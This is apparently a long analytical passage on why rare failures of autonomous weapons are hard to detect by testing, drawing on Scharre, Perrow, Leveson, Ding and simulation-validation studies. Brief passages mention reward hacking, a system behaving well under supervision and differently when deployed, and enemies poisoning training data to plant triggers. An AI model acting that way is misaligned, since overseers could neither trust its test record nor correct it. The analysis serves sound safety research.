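Civil aviation's figure of one failure per billion hours comes from a rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Littlewood and Strigini cite an analysis of American aviation records, which tentatively estimated that avionics software failed about once in every 10 million to 100 million hours in systems whose failures had led to official safety directives. Although that is extremely reliable by most standards, a fleet of 1,000 airliners flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so it would have between one and ten such failures, not all of them catastrophic.

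The American submarine service shows that sustained effort can make failures much rarer. According to an admiral's 2003 testimony, which Scharre quotes, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict controls on design, materials, construction and testing. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost only one, the Scorpion, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification.

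The Navy's 40 years without losing a certified submarine are good evidence that it greatly reduced the risk, but they can't show that the risk is zero. At 95 percent confidence, that record is compatible with an average of one loss every 13 years. Scharre doubts that other forces could match the Navy's programme. He notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and considers it effectively impossible to apply such strict standards to all autonomous weapons in many countries.

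### A thousand copies of one fault

The figures so far are based on independent failures, but weapons of the same type usually run the same software and so have the same faults. Suppose a force has 1,000 weapons, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing each day. If they fail independently, the force will average one failure a day. It will have no failures on about 37 percent of days, and will have more than five failures in a day less than once every four years.

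Now suppose that a single fault causes all the failures and affects every weapon at once. The average is still one failure a day, but the force will have no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 weapons will fail on the remaining day. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units or safeguards fail together.

A shared fault of this kind is easy to miss. The force would have a 69 percent chance of getting through its first year without a failure. Its analysts might then count 365,000 days of weapon use and conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the daily failure rate was below one in 120,000. The true rate would be more than 100 times higher. They would have counted 1,000 weapons on the same day as 1,000 independent exposures, although a shared fault makes them equivalent to a single exposure.

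The accumulation formula overstates the chance of any failure when weapons share a fault. It gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 weapons will fail on a given day, but if the fault is fully shared, the chance is only 0.1 percent. A shared fault therefore makes failure on a given day less likely but much more serious, because the weapons fail together.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. A program normally gives the same result on the same input, so identical copies will fail together if they all meet the same conditions at once. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computer systems shut down, and the US Air Force nearly lost the planes. An enemy might cause the same effect deliberately by using one new form of jamming along an entire front.

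If the copies meet the difficult conditions at different times, the same failure will recur in one weapon after another. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon, mentions two crashes in which a Tesla using its driver-assistance system hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles per hour. Investigators had not yet established the causes, which may have been different. But the study warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once across a force.

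The timing matters because people can intervene between failures that happen one at a time. After the first mistaken attack, a commander may be able to ground the other 999 weapons while engineers look for the cause. If all the weapons fail within a few minutes, the commander has no time to do this. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do together, as well as the damage one could do.

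Even a small shared risk can be serious. Suppose only 1 percent of each weapon's daily risk comes from a fully shared fault, and the rest is independent. The force will see roughly one failure a day, and nothing in its records will suggest a common cause. But over 20 years, there is a 7 percent chance that all 1,000 weapons will fail on the same day. Using different software in different units would help, although even separately written programs tend to share some failures.

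### Don't people make more mistakes?

Human mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose air-defence crews attack one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft they encounter, while an autonomous weapon attacks one in 10,000. Over a million encounters, the crews would attack about 1,000 friendly aircraft and the weapon about 100. A military that rejected the weapon because its failures were inevitable would therefore make about 900 more mistaken attacks.

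The gap might also widen over time. Engineers can install a fix in every copy of the weapon, while an army has to teach the same lesson to each new group of recruits. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some commit atrocities on purpose. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, and he cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties. Waymo's driverless taxis have already caused far fewer injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance.

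This objection is right about averages. If the weapon made a tenth as many mistakes where it is used, and each mistake did the same harm, it would be wrong to reject it merely because it would eventually fail. But the two error rates above are invented, and Scharre gives no measured rate for either soldiers or autonomous weapons. Waymo's record is an imperfect guide because a military would usually have to compare the crews' record in war with the weapon's record in trials, which could make the weapon look much better than it is.

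Scharre's main reply is that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, because people in the same situation often come to different conclusions.

Suppose that each of 1,000 crews has an independent one in 1,000 chance of making a mistaken attack on any day. Suppose also that 1,000 autonomous weapons all share a fault that has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on any day and makes each of them attack one wrong target. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, the crews would make about 10,000 mistaken attacks. The weapons' fault would appear once on average, and each appearance would cause 1,000 mistaken attacks in one day.

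Someone who still prefers the crews has to believe that 1,000 mistaken attacks in one day are worse than 10,000 spread over 27 years. That is hard to defend if deaths are the only harm and each attack kills equally many people. It is easier to defend if the attacks could destroy most of an air force during a war, or if they hit a nuclear-armed neighbour during a crisis. A government can apologise for one mistaken attack and investigate it, but its neighbour is unlikely to believe that 1,000 were an accident.

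Scharre probably overstates how independent people's errors are. Soldiers share training, maps and intelligence reports, and a wrong map can lead many units to attack the same wrong building. Some aircraft are presumably difficult for any crew to identify, just as some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle. So human errors are correlated too, though it is hard to imagine 1,000 crews all making the same mistake in the same minute.

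The alternative to an autonomous weapon is also usually a person working with a machine, not a person alone. Scharre compares an autonomous weapon with a semi-autonomous one that may use the same sensors and software but needs a person to approve each attack. That person can prevent mistaken attacks without being more accurate than the machine. Suppose the weapon alone would attack 100 friendly aircraft in a million exposures, and an operator stops 90 of those attacks. The weapon would then attack ten friendly aircraft, even if the same operator working without the machine would have attacked 1,000. Approval takes time, and the operator will sometimes block a correct attack. Either may be unacceptable when missiles are seconds away. The benefit also depends on the operator noticing the machine's mistakes, so it disappears if the operator approves whatever the machine recommends.

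## Why do complex systems fail in ways that no test foresaw?

Testers can choose their trials instead of drawing them at random, and varied trials can expose more faults than similar ones. But a complex weapon can meet far more combinations of conditions than anyone could test, and some of its failures depend on a condition that nobody thought to test.

### Combinations and coverage

Suppose a weapon's behaviour depends on 50 conditions, each either present or absent, such as rain, jamming or a friendly aircraft nearby. These conditions can combine in 2^50 ways, or about 10^15. A computer running 1,000 simulated tests per second would take about 36,000 years to try every combination, and one more condition would double the time.

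A fault may depend on only two of the 50 conditions. If the weapon misreads its radar whenever it is raining and an enemy is jamming, any test with both will expose the fault, whatever the other 48 conditions are. Testers can therefore try to cover all four combinations of every pair of conditions: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. Fifty conditions form 1,225 pairs, but nine tests can cover them all.

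In the first test, all 50 conditions are absent, which covers the case where both conditions in any pair are absent. Each condition is present in exactly five of the other eight tests, and no two conditions have the same five. This is possible because there are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight. Any two conditions occur together at least twice, because five and five make ten and there are only eight tests. Each also occurs without the other at least once, because their sets of five differ.

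Engineers call this combinatorial testing. The nine tests will expose any fault that one condition causes, or that two cause together, provided the fault appears every time and the testers notice it. But they reveal little about faults that need many conditions at once. Ten conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, so nine tests leave at least 1,015 combinations untried.

Larger combinations take many more tests. Suppose testers toss a coin to decide whether each of the 50 conditions is present in each test. To have at least a 95 percent chance of including every possible combination of a given size, they need roughly this many tests:

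| Conditions that must combine | Random tests needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 110 |
| 6 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 34,000 |
| 20 | 51 million |

A well-planned set of tests can be smaller than a random one, as the nine tests for pairs show. But even a well-planned set needs at least 1,024 tests to cover combinations of ten, and about a million to cover combinations of 20. A computer could run 51 million quick simulated tests in about 14 hours, but a range that fires ten missiles a day would need more than nine years to run 34,000.

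A single event can bring about many conditions at once, which makes their combination more likely than if they were independent. Ten independent conditions, each present one time in ten, would all coincide only once in ten billion exposures, and testers could perhaps ignore that combination. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had protection against earthquakes, loss of grid power and floods, but one earthquake in 2011 brought all three. As Scharre recounts, it cut the grid power and sent waves of more than 40 feet over the plant's 30-foot flood walls, which disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. In battle, one attack can likewise bring jamming, decoys, damaged radios and a crowded sky within a few minutes.

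Combinatorial testing also depends on the testers' list of conditions. Treating jamming as either present or absent hides the differences between types of jamming. A fault may depend on the order of events or on how long a computer has been running, and testers may not have listed either.

### Where the surprises come from

Coding errors can survive testing when crews use a system differently from how its developers expected. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that Army investigators blamed a timing error. The longer the computer ran, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave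 it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

A system can also fail when every component works. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly to port near Singapore and hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. According to Ding, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. The sailors became confused about which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. They were tired and poorly trained on the system. The Navy found that the software had performed flawlessly, so checking it against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

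A system can fail in ways its designers didn't foresee even when they know its environment well. In 2007, computers on F-22s failed as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Scharre described the failure as a total shutdown. The later *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a narrower failure, in which the aircraft lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. Both accounts cite the same televised remarks by a retired general, so the narrower one is safer to rely on.

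The F-22's designers knew that the date line existed, but testing had not identified how the software would react to crossing it. A single simulated crossing would probably have exposed the failure, which didn't require ten conditions at once. But pairwise testing would have missed it unless someone had included the date line among the conditions to test.

### Inputs that learned systems have not seen

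For learned software, testers can't even write a reliable list of conditions. The program takes in every pixel of an image, and its developers don't know which patterns it relies on. A black-and-white image of only 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3010 possible versions. Covering every pair of pixels would take few tests but reveal little, because a pattern across thousands of pixels distinguishes a tank from a tractor.

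Developers usually test a learned model on examples held back from its training, commonly by splitting one dataset at random into a training part and a testing part (Colijn and Podar, 2025, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*). This shows whether the model has done more than memorize its training examples. But a random split makes the two parts resemble each other. If developers collected all the images in summer, neither part contains snow, so a score of 99 percent doesn't measure how the model will perform in winter.

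The model's accuracy can also fall while its software stays the same. Colijn and Podar give the example of combatants who change uniforms during a war, so that a model trained on the old uniforms misclassifies them. A long conflict can also change the landscape where the model operates. Test results for a learned system therefore go out of date as the world changes.

Learned systems also make errors that people would not. A soldier might mistake a distant friendly tank for an enemy one, especially at dusk, but would hardly mistake static for an animal, as the image-recognition networks in Scharre's example did. Scharre thinks the occasional mistake matters less than how alien the mistakes are, because alien mistakes are hard for people to predict. Testers tend to choose cases they would find difficult themselves, such as fog and camouflage, so their tests may miss a network's worst weaknesses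 if it struggles with quite different images.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues wrote that this vulnerability to misleading images was common in the neural networks then in wide use. Training a network on such images helped somewhat, but there was no known solution. They added that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that the network learned the wrong thing. Testers might then not find the flaw before the enemy used the input he had prepared to trigger it.

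Systems trained to pursue a goal, rather than only to label images, can fail in further ways. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire, which starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud too. They also warn that a system might behave well while its developers supervise it and differently once deployed. Testing would be especially poor at catching this failure, because the failure would depend on the difference between a test and real use. Even a million clean trials would be no evidence against it. However, their examples are imagined and they report no measurements, so they explain how current methods could produce such failures but don't show how often they do.

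More capable models may avoid some of the mistakes of older software. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre argued that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that today's language models seem able to take the stakes and the wider context into account.

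She may be right that a current model would have shared Petrov's doubts. But she is relying on her impression from conversations, and a model that reasons well about a described situation may still misread raw sensor data. Scharre added that even a system that works very well in testing will face an enemy whose actions nobody knows in advance.

### Why Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable

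In *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Such systems combine two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that a fault in one part spreads to others faster than people can respond. In a system with both, small faults will occasionally combine into a serious accident before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called this a normal accident because it results from the nature of the system, even if it is rare.

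The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In Scharre's account, which follows Perrow's, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water couldn't reach the reactor, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. As the reactor overheated, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the core still produced heat and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All these faults occurred within 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

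The accident killed nobody, but the cleanup cost $1 billion. Each fault was simple, and engineers could have prevented any one of them, but they had little hope of foreseeing that these particular faults would occur together.

Any one combination of this kind is extremely unlikely, but a large plant has many combinations. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, each of which is independently faulty on one day in 100. Any given set of five parts will all be faulty on only one day in ten billion. But there are about 8 trillion sets of five. If just one set in ten million is dangerous, the plant will have a dangerous combination about once every 33 years. To prevent every such combination, engineers would have to find about 825,000 dangerous sets among the 8 trillion.

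These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of the combinations in a real system is dangerous. If the share were a hundred times smaller, the plant would run for about 3,300 years on average before such an accident. This uncertainty supports Scharre's view that designers often can't predict the accident rate of a complex system. It also means complexity alone doesn't show that the rate is high enough to matter during a weapon's service life.

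Adding safeguards may not solve the problem, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that complex systems can contain feedback loops that operators can't observe directly. Operators have to infer that these loops exist, and may miss one that doesn't fit their idea of how the system works.

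Perrow also thought that tight coupling and complexity required opposite kinds of management. People running a tightly coupled system have to follow orders from the centre quickly, because small faults escalate, but in a complex system the people on the spot need the freedom to work out what has gone wrong. An organisation that runs a system with both properties cannot fully meet both needs.

UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled, or to belong to larger systems that are. Horowitz and colleagues explain that automation can tighten the coupling because it removes the time and opportunity for someone to step in. Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the warning, which was caused by sunlight on clouds. If the Soviet system had launched missiles automatically, no one could have stopped that false warning from causing a nuclear attack.

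Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because a defender can answer any long record without accidents by saying that the accident is still to come. Comparing many systems would be a better test. The theory would be weakened if complex, tightly coupled systems had no more accidents per hour than simple ones of similar danger, or if their accident rates kept falling towards zero as people gained experience. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s, so experience helps, but he thinks it can never remove the risk entirely.

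Scharre also applies the theory too broadly. He includes the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, although he traces the first to faulty O-ring seals and the second to falling foam. A single defective part destroying a spacecraft is different from several individually harmless faults combining to cause an accident. If every accident that designers failed to foresee counts as normal, the theory can hardly be wrong, but it no longer explains why some systems are more dangerous than others.

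### Can a careful organisation prevent them?

Some researchers reply to Perrow that certain organisations, which they call high-reliability organisations, run complex and hazardous technology for decades with very few accidents. These organisations typically put safety first, study small failures closely, and defer to experienced operators. They also centralise authority in some situations and give it to the people on the spot in others, which is meant to overcome the conflict Perrow described.

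One of the best examples is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which the Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Up to then, 454 people had died in 16 non-combat submarine losses, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. The Navy changed the safety criterion 37 times in 11 years before setting out the requirements in a manual in 1974, according to testimony published by SpaceRef. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for building and maintaining ships, says the Navy has still not lost a certified submarine. A NAVSEA speaker stressed the need to analyse near misses, because a related problem is much more likely after one.

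The comparison with the years before 1963 makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it probably was. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, cautions that the number of accidental losses depends on what one counts, since some submarines sank in shipyards and the Navy raised others and returned them to service. Losses had also become less frequent before SUBSAFE began. Three of the 16 came after 1944, in 1949, 1958 and 1963, or about one every six years.

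At that lower rate of one loss every six years, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines in the next 40 years, instead of the 13 implied by the average since 1915. It lost one, the uncertified Scorpion. The chance of losing so few at the lower rate would have been only about 1 percent, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. But these figures don't show how much of it came from SUBSAFE and how much from better submarines and training over the same period.

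SUBSAFE also deals with a narrower problem than autonomous weapons pose. It is mainly meant to keep seawater out of the submarine and to let the crew surface if some gets in. Engineers know what flooding is and can inspect the pipes, welds and valves that prevent it. When the Navy introduced electronic controls for steering submarines, it set up a separate safety programme for them. According to the Naval Institute article, it did so before any accident had occurred, because its engineers saw that the risks resembled those of aircraft with similar controls. The need for a separate programme suggests that controls on pipes and welds were not enough to make software safe.

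In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explains why he doubts that other armed forces could match this record. He writes that high reliability requires frequent experience under real conditions, a lot of time and money, and leaders who put safety above their other aims. He thinks American submariners, carrier deck crews and crews of the Aegis naval system meet these conditions, but that military organisations in general do not. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, told him that the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they keep ready. If a commander makes the training harder, fewer crews may pass.

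High-reliability organisations depend on experienced people noticing that something is slightly wrong and acting before it gets worse, but a fully autonomous weapon has no such person present during an attack. Its makers and maintenance crews can still work to the highest standards, but that helps mainly with problems they can find before launch. A military that rarely uses the weapon also gets little of the real experience that these organisations need.

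An organisation that had all the traits of high reliability and still had frequent serious accidents would be evidence against high reliability theory. But after almost any accident, investigators find that someone ignored a warning or broke a rule, so a defender of the theory can say that the organisation was never highly reliable. To rule out that defence, researchers would have to rate organisations first and count their accidents afterwards.

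### Do the causes lie in design?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that both theories misplace the cause because they equate reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. A system can be unsafe even if its components are reliable, as the McCain's navigation software shows, and a component can fail without danger if the design allows for it.

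In Leveson's view, accidents happen because people failed to identify or enforce a limit on how the whole system may behave. For the McCain, one such limit might have been that only one station may control the propellers at a time. Engineers can look for such limits while they design the system and build in controls to enforce them. Accidents are therefore not inevitable in the way Perrow thought, and vigilant operators can't make up for a design that lacks a necessary control.

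Testers who check a weapon against its requirements can't discover that a requirement is missing. They might notice the gap by accident, but only if a trial happened to include conditions in which the weapon did something alarming.

An accident would count against Leveson's account if engineers had identified every relevant limit and all the controls had worked. But in hindsight, someone can nearly always name a limit that would have prevented the accident. After the F-22 incident, for example, it was easy to say that the software had to tolerate a change of date. A more useful test would compare how many hazards her method and other methods find before accidents happen.

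Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also looks at decisions made long before the accident, but he concentrates on how armed forces buy software. The Pentagon has traditionally used the waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the software, and its future users try it only near the end. By then the basic design is too expensive to change. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage.

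He argues that this process causes accidents in three ways. It produces confusing displays and controls, gives developers few chances to learn how crews will really use the system, and leaves known problems unrepaired. He cites the Dhahran failure as a case where specialists knew about a fault but misjudged its importance. His example of confusing displays is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but it was climbing. In the 1970s an engineer with combat experience had pressed for the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. His managers didn't adopt the idea, so crews had to work out the change themselves by comparing readings taken at different times.

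Ding also traces the Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft mainly to this process. The Navy modernised the McCain's navigation system without consulting its own experts on how people use controls. When it surveyed ship crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

His contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its software unit, which releases small changes often and asks users about each one. The evacuation's 2,627 flights were more than the software could handle, and the software began to have outages. Kessel Run's engineers worked with the planners and fixed it within 12 hours.

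Ding chose accidents that other researchers had used to support the rival theories, so his three cases are a harder test than hand-picked ones would be. But studying accidents can't by itself show that the waterfall model makes them more likely. If 95 percent of military software came from waterfall projects, about 95 percent of software accidents would involve them even if the method made no difference. The Kabul case is a single success over 17 days, with a planning tool rather than a weapon. Ding acknowledges that it doesn't prove safety over years of use, and that all his cases are American.

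Ding says the best evidence for his theory would be an accident caused by a known software weakness, if the weakness had not made the system more complex and better training could not have removed the danger. An accident caused by a new interaction that no user could have foreseen would support Perrow's theory instead. Stronger evidence against Ding's theory would be a finding that software built with early and constant feedback from crews caused as many accidents, for the same amount of use, as waterfall software. Nobody appears to have made that comparison for weapons.

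Ding's remedy also makes rare failures harder to rule out by testing. Developers who respond quickly to crews have to change the software often, and strictly speaking, each new version restarts the count of failure-free trials. A military would probably still gain from frequent changes if they removed common faults, but it would know less about how often the latest version fails in rare conditions. Early advice from sailors might well have prevented the McCain's collision, but early advice from pilots would have prevented the F-22s' computer failures only if a pilot had thought to ask about the date line.

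## Can simulation, targeted search or proof replace missing trials?

When engineers can't run enough trials to find rare failures, they can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, write a program that searches for failures, prove that the software obeys a rule, or add a simple component that overrides the software. The value of these methods depends mainly on how well the engineers' description of the world matches the real conditions of use.

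### Simulating dangerous conditions more often

Most runs of an ordinary simulation pass without incident and reveal little about rare failures. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions far more common in the simulation than in real use, and then corrects for this. Each run gets a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the simulation. For N runs:

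estimated failure rate = (total weight of the runs that failed) / N

Suppose one type of jamming arises in one of every 100,000 uses of a weapon and makes it fail in 2 percent of those uses. The true failure rate from this cause is 2 in 10 million. Testers simulate the jamming in 500 of 1,000 runs and see about ten failures. Jamming is 50,000 times as common in these runs as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50,000, and the estimate is also 2 in 10 million. Plain sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce ten failures. With only ten failures, though, the testers can narrow the true rate only to a range of about 1 to 4 in 10 million.

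The testers can also recompute the result for a different war without running anything again. If an enemy used this jamming against one use in five, the same ten failures would imply a failure rate of one in 250, which is 20,000 times higher.

However, the estimate covers only failures that the jamming causes. The other 500 runs used the ordinary mix of conditions, and each has a weight of about 2. If one of them had failed, the estimate would have risen to about 0.2 percent, or 10,000 times as much. Five hundred runs without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 percent, so the weapon may have another fault that causes far more failures than the jamming does.

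Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit on the failure rate that allows for such missed faults. If half the runs come from the ordinary mix, the limit at 95 percent confidence can't be lower than about 17 divided by the total number of runs. For the 1,000 runs in the example, that is 1.7 percent. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 17 million runs, compared with 3 million failure-free runs of plain sampling. In the researchers' simulation of a car braking behind another, their limit approached the true failure rate faster than the plain-sampling limit. But this advantage appears only when testers can do so many runs that plain sampling would find many failures too.

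*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an account of the same method by the certification company DNV, points out that even this limit holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the assumed mix of conditions is right. A condition missing from the simulator never comes up in a run, so the failures it causes get no weight. For example, reweighting runs from a simulated world without the International Date Line could not have revealed that F-22s' computers would fail when the aircraft crossed it.

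### Searching for failures automatically

In the jamming example, the testers already knew which condition was dangerous. When testers don't know this, a program can search for dangerous conditions by running a simulation, scoring how close the system came to failing, and using the score to choose the conditions for the next run.

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined this kind of search with importance sampling. They trained the other cars in a traffic simulator to endanger a self-driving car. The cars mostly drove as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one made a dangerous move, such as cutting in. To make the training work, the researchers discarded the uneventful moments, which in one experiment were 99.3 percent of the data. They weighted each crash by how likely the same moves were in ordinary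 traffic.

The self-driving car crashed about 20,000 times as often in this hostile traffic as in ordinary simulated traffic. On a two-lane motorway, the method needed about 91,000 short drives to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million. The researchers also simulated 234 million ordinary drives and got a matching crash rate, which is good evidence that the weighting works.

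They then tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million tests on each. They did not check this result by running the ordinary tests, and the car had no real traffic to detect. The study varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, not other factors such as weather.

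A weapon programme would struggle to copy this, because the weights came from large records of how people drive. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) relied on similar records in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They chose 118 test cases from 55,920 recorded stretches of normal driving and 90 recorded crashes, so that the set resembled real traffic but included its rare extremes. No military has such records of its next war, so its testers can search for conditions that make a weapon fail, but they would have to guess how often those conditions will occur.

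For a weapon, the search may be more valuable than the estimate, because testers are looking for the same worst condition that an enemy will look for. If testers find it first, engineers can repair the fault or commanders can keep the weapon away from that condition.

A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that does. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), engineers using these methods deem a system safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Finding no failure is weak evidence of safety unless the engineers know how good the search was. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that one search method did no better than random sampling on a robot grasping task. Each attempt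 counted only as a success or a failure, so the method depended heavily on the failures already in its starting data. A weapon's decision to fire also has only two outcomes, although testers could score each trial by the confidence its software assigned to the target.

### How far can testers trust the simulator?

The best check on a simulation is to re-create its failures in the real world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes such a check at a Californian test site, which the researchers had first copied in detail in a simulator. In the scenario, a self-driving car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated, and went on. The simulations varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases.

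The researchers then staged seven of the cases with a real car and a dummy. In eight runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation, the car came too close five times and hit the dummy once. In 15 runs of cases that had been safe, it came too close once. Simulation had therefore revealed a real weakness with far less work than a search on the track would have taken, since eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day for about 25 runs.

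The one surprise is more worrying. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in that case, further than in one of the cases the researchers had classed as robustly safe. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres in one run. One failure in 15 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the runs were only a weak test of the "safe" label for a weapon's purposes.

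Simulators tend to be better at showing which conditions cause failure than exactly when it happens. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which mapped the failures of simulated robot arms, cites earlier work for this and cautions that the failure boundaries it found hold only in the simulator until someone checks them on real robots. This favours using simulation to find faults rather than to calculate a failure rate of one in a million.

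Engineers can measure some of the gap between a simulator and the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a way to bound this gap, with a stated probability that the bound is right. Taking more samples makes the bound tighter. But a small difference in the input can still produce a large difference in behaviour, because software has decision thresholds. If a weapon fires when its confidence reaches 90 percent, it will fire on a real radar image that gives 91 percent but not on a simulated one that gives 89 percent.

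A weapon simulator also has to represent an enemy who is trying to do something new. Schmidt and Guertin have both run the Pentagon's operational test office. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), they support wider use of digital twins, which are detailed software models of real systems. But they warn that an inaccurate twin can give decision-makers overly optimistic results, and that simulation can't yet fully replace real trials.

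### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof can cover every case at once. Engineers write a rule in mathematical notation, build a mathematical model of the software and its surroundings, and show by logic that nothing the model allows can break the rule. In principle, one proof could cover all 10^15 combinations of 50 conditions. Researchers have proved, for example, that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires.

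A proof applies only to the model, and the model may be wrong. In a constructed example, Dietrich and colleagues took a set of speeds and gaps calculated to let a following car always avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. From 30 metres per second, the first car stops in 56 metres and the second in 150. Some of the supposedly safe starting points led to collisions, even though the calculation was correct for the first car.

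The rule can also be wrong. In the pedestrian experiment, the rule required the car's centre to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. A distance of 2.4 metres breaks this rule, but the pedestrian could be 30 centimetres from the front bumper or almost a metre and a half from the door. The researchers found that some violations were not close to being collisions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing software, adds that a specification may be incomplete or contradict itself, and that the proving software may have faults.

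"Attack only lawful targets" is much harder to express than a distance. Under the laws of war, a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, while a civilian becomes one while taking a direct part in the fighting. Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These judgements depend on people's intentions and the commander's plans, which no sensor measures, and lawyers can disagree about them even when they know all the facts.

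Engineers could prove that the weapon follows a substitute rule, such as never firing unless its software is at least 99 percent confident that it sees a tank. But a weapon could obey that rule and still mistake something else for a tank. The networks in Scharre's example classified static as an animal with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Proof is more useful for rules about the machine itself, such as never firing after it receives an order to stop.

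### Simple components that override complex ones

A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that overrides a complex one when the complex one goes outside set limits. Engineers then don't have to foresee why the complex component might go wrong, as long as the monitor can detect when it is about to do something dangerous.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014, is a successful example. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to recover, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn, and it has saved several other pilots.

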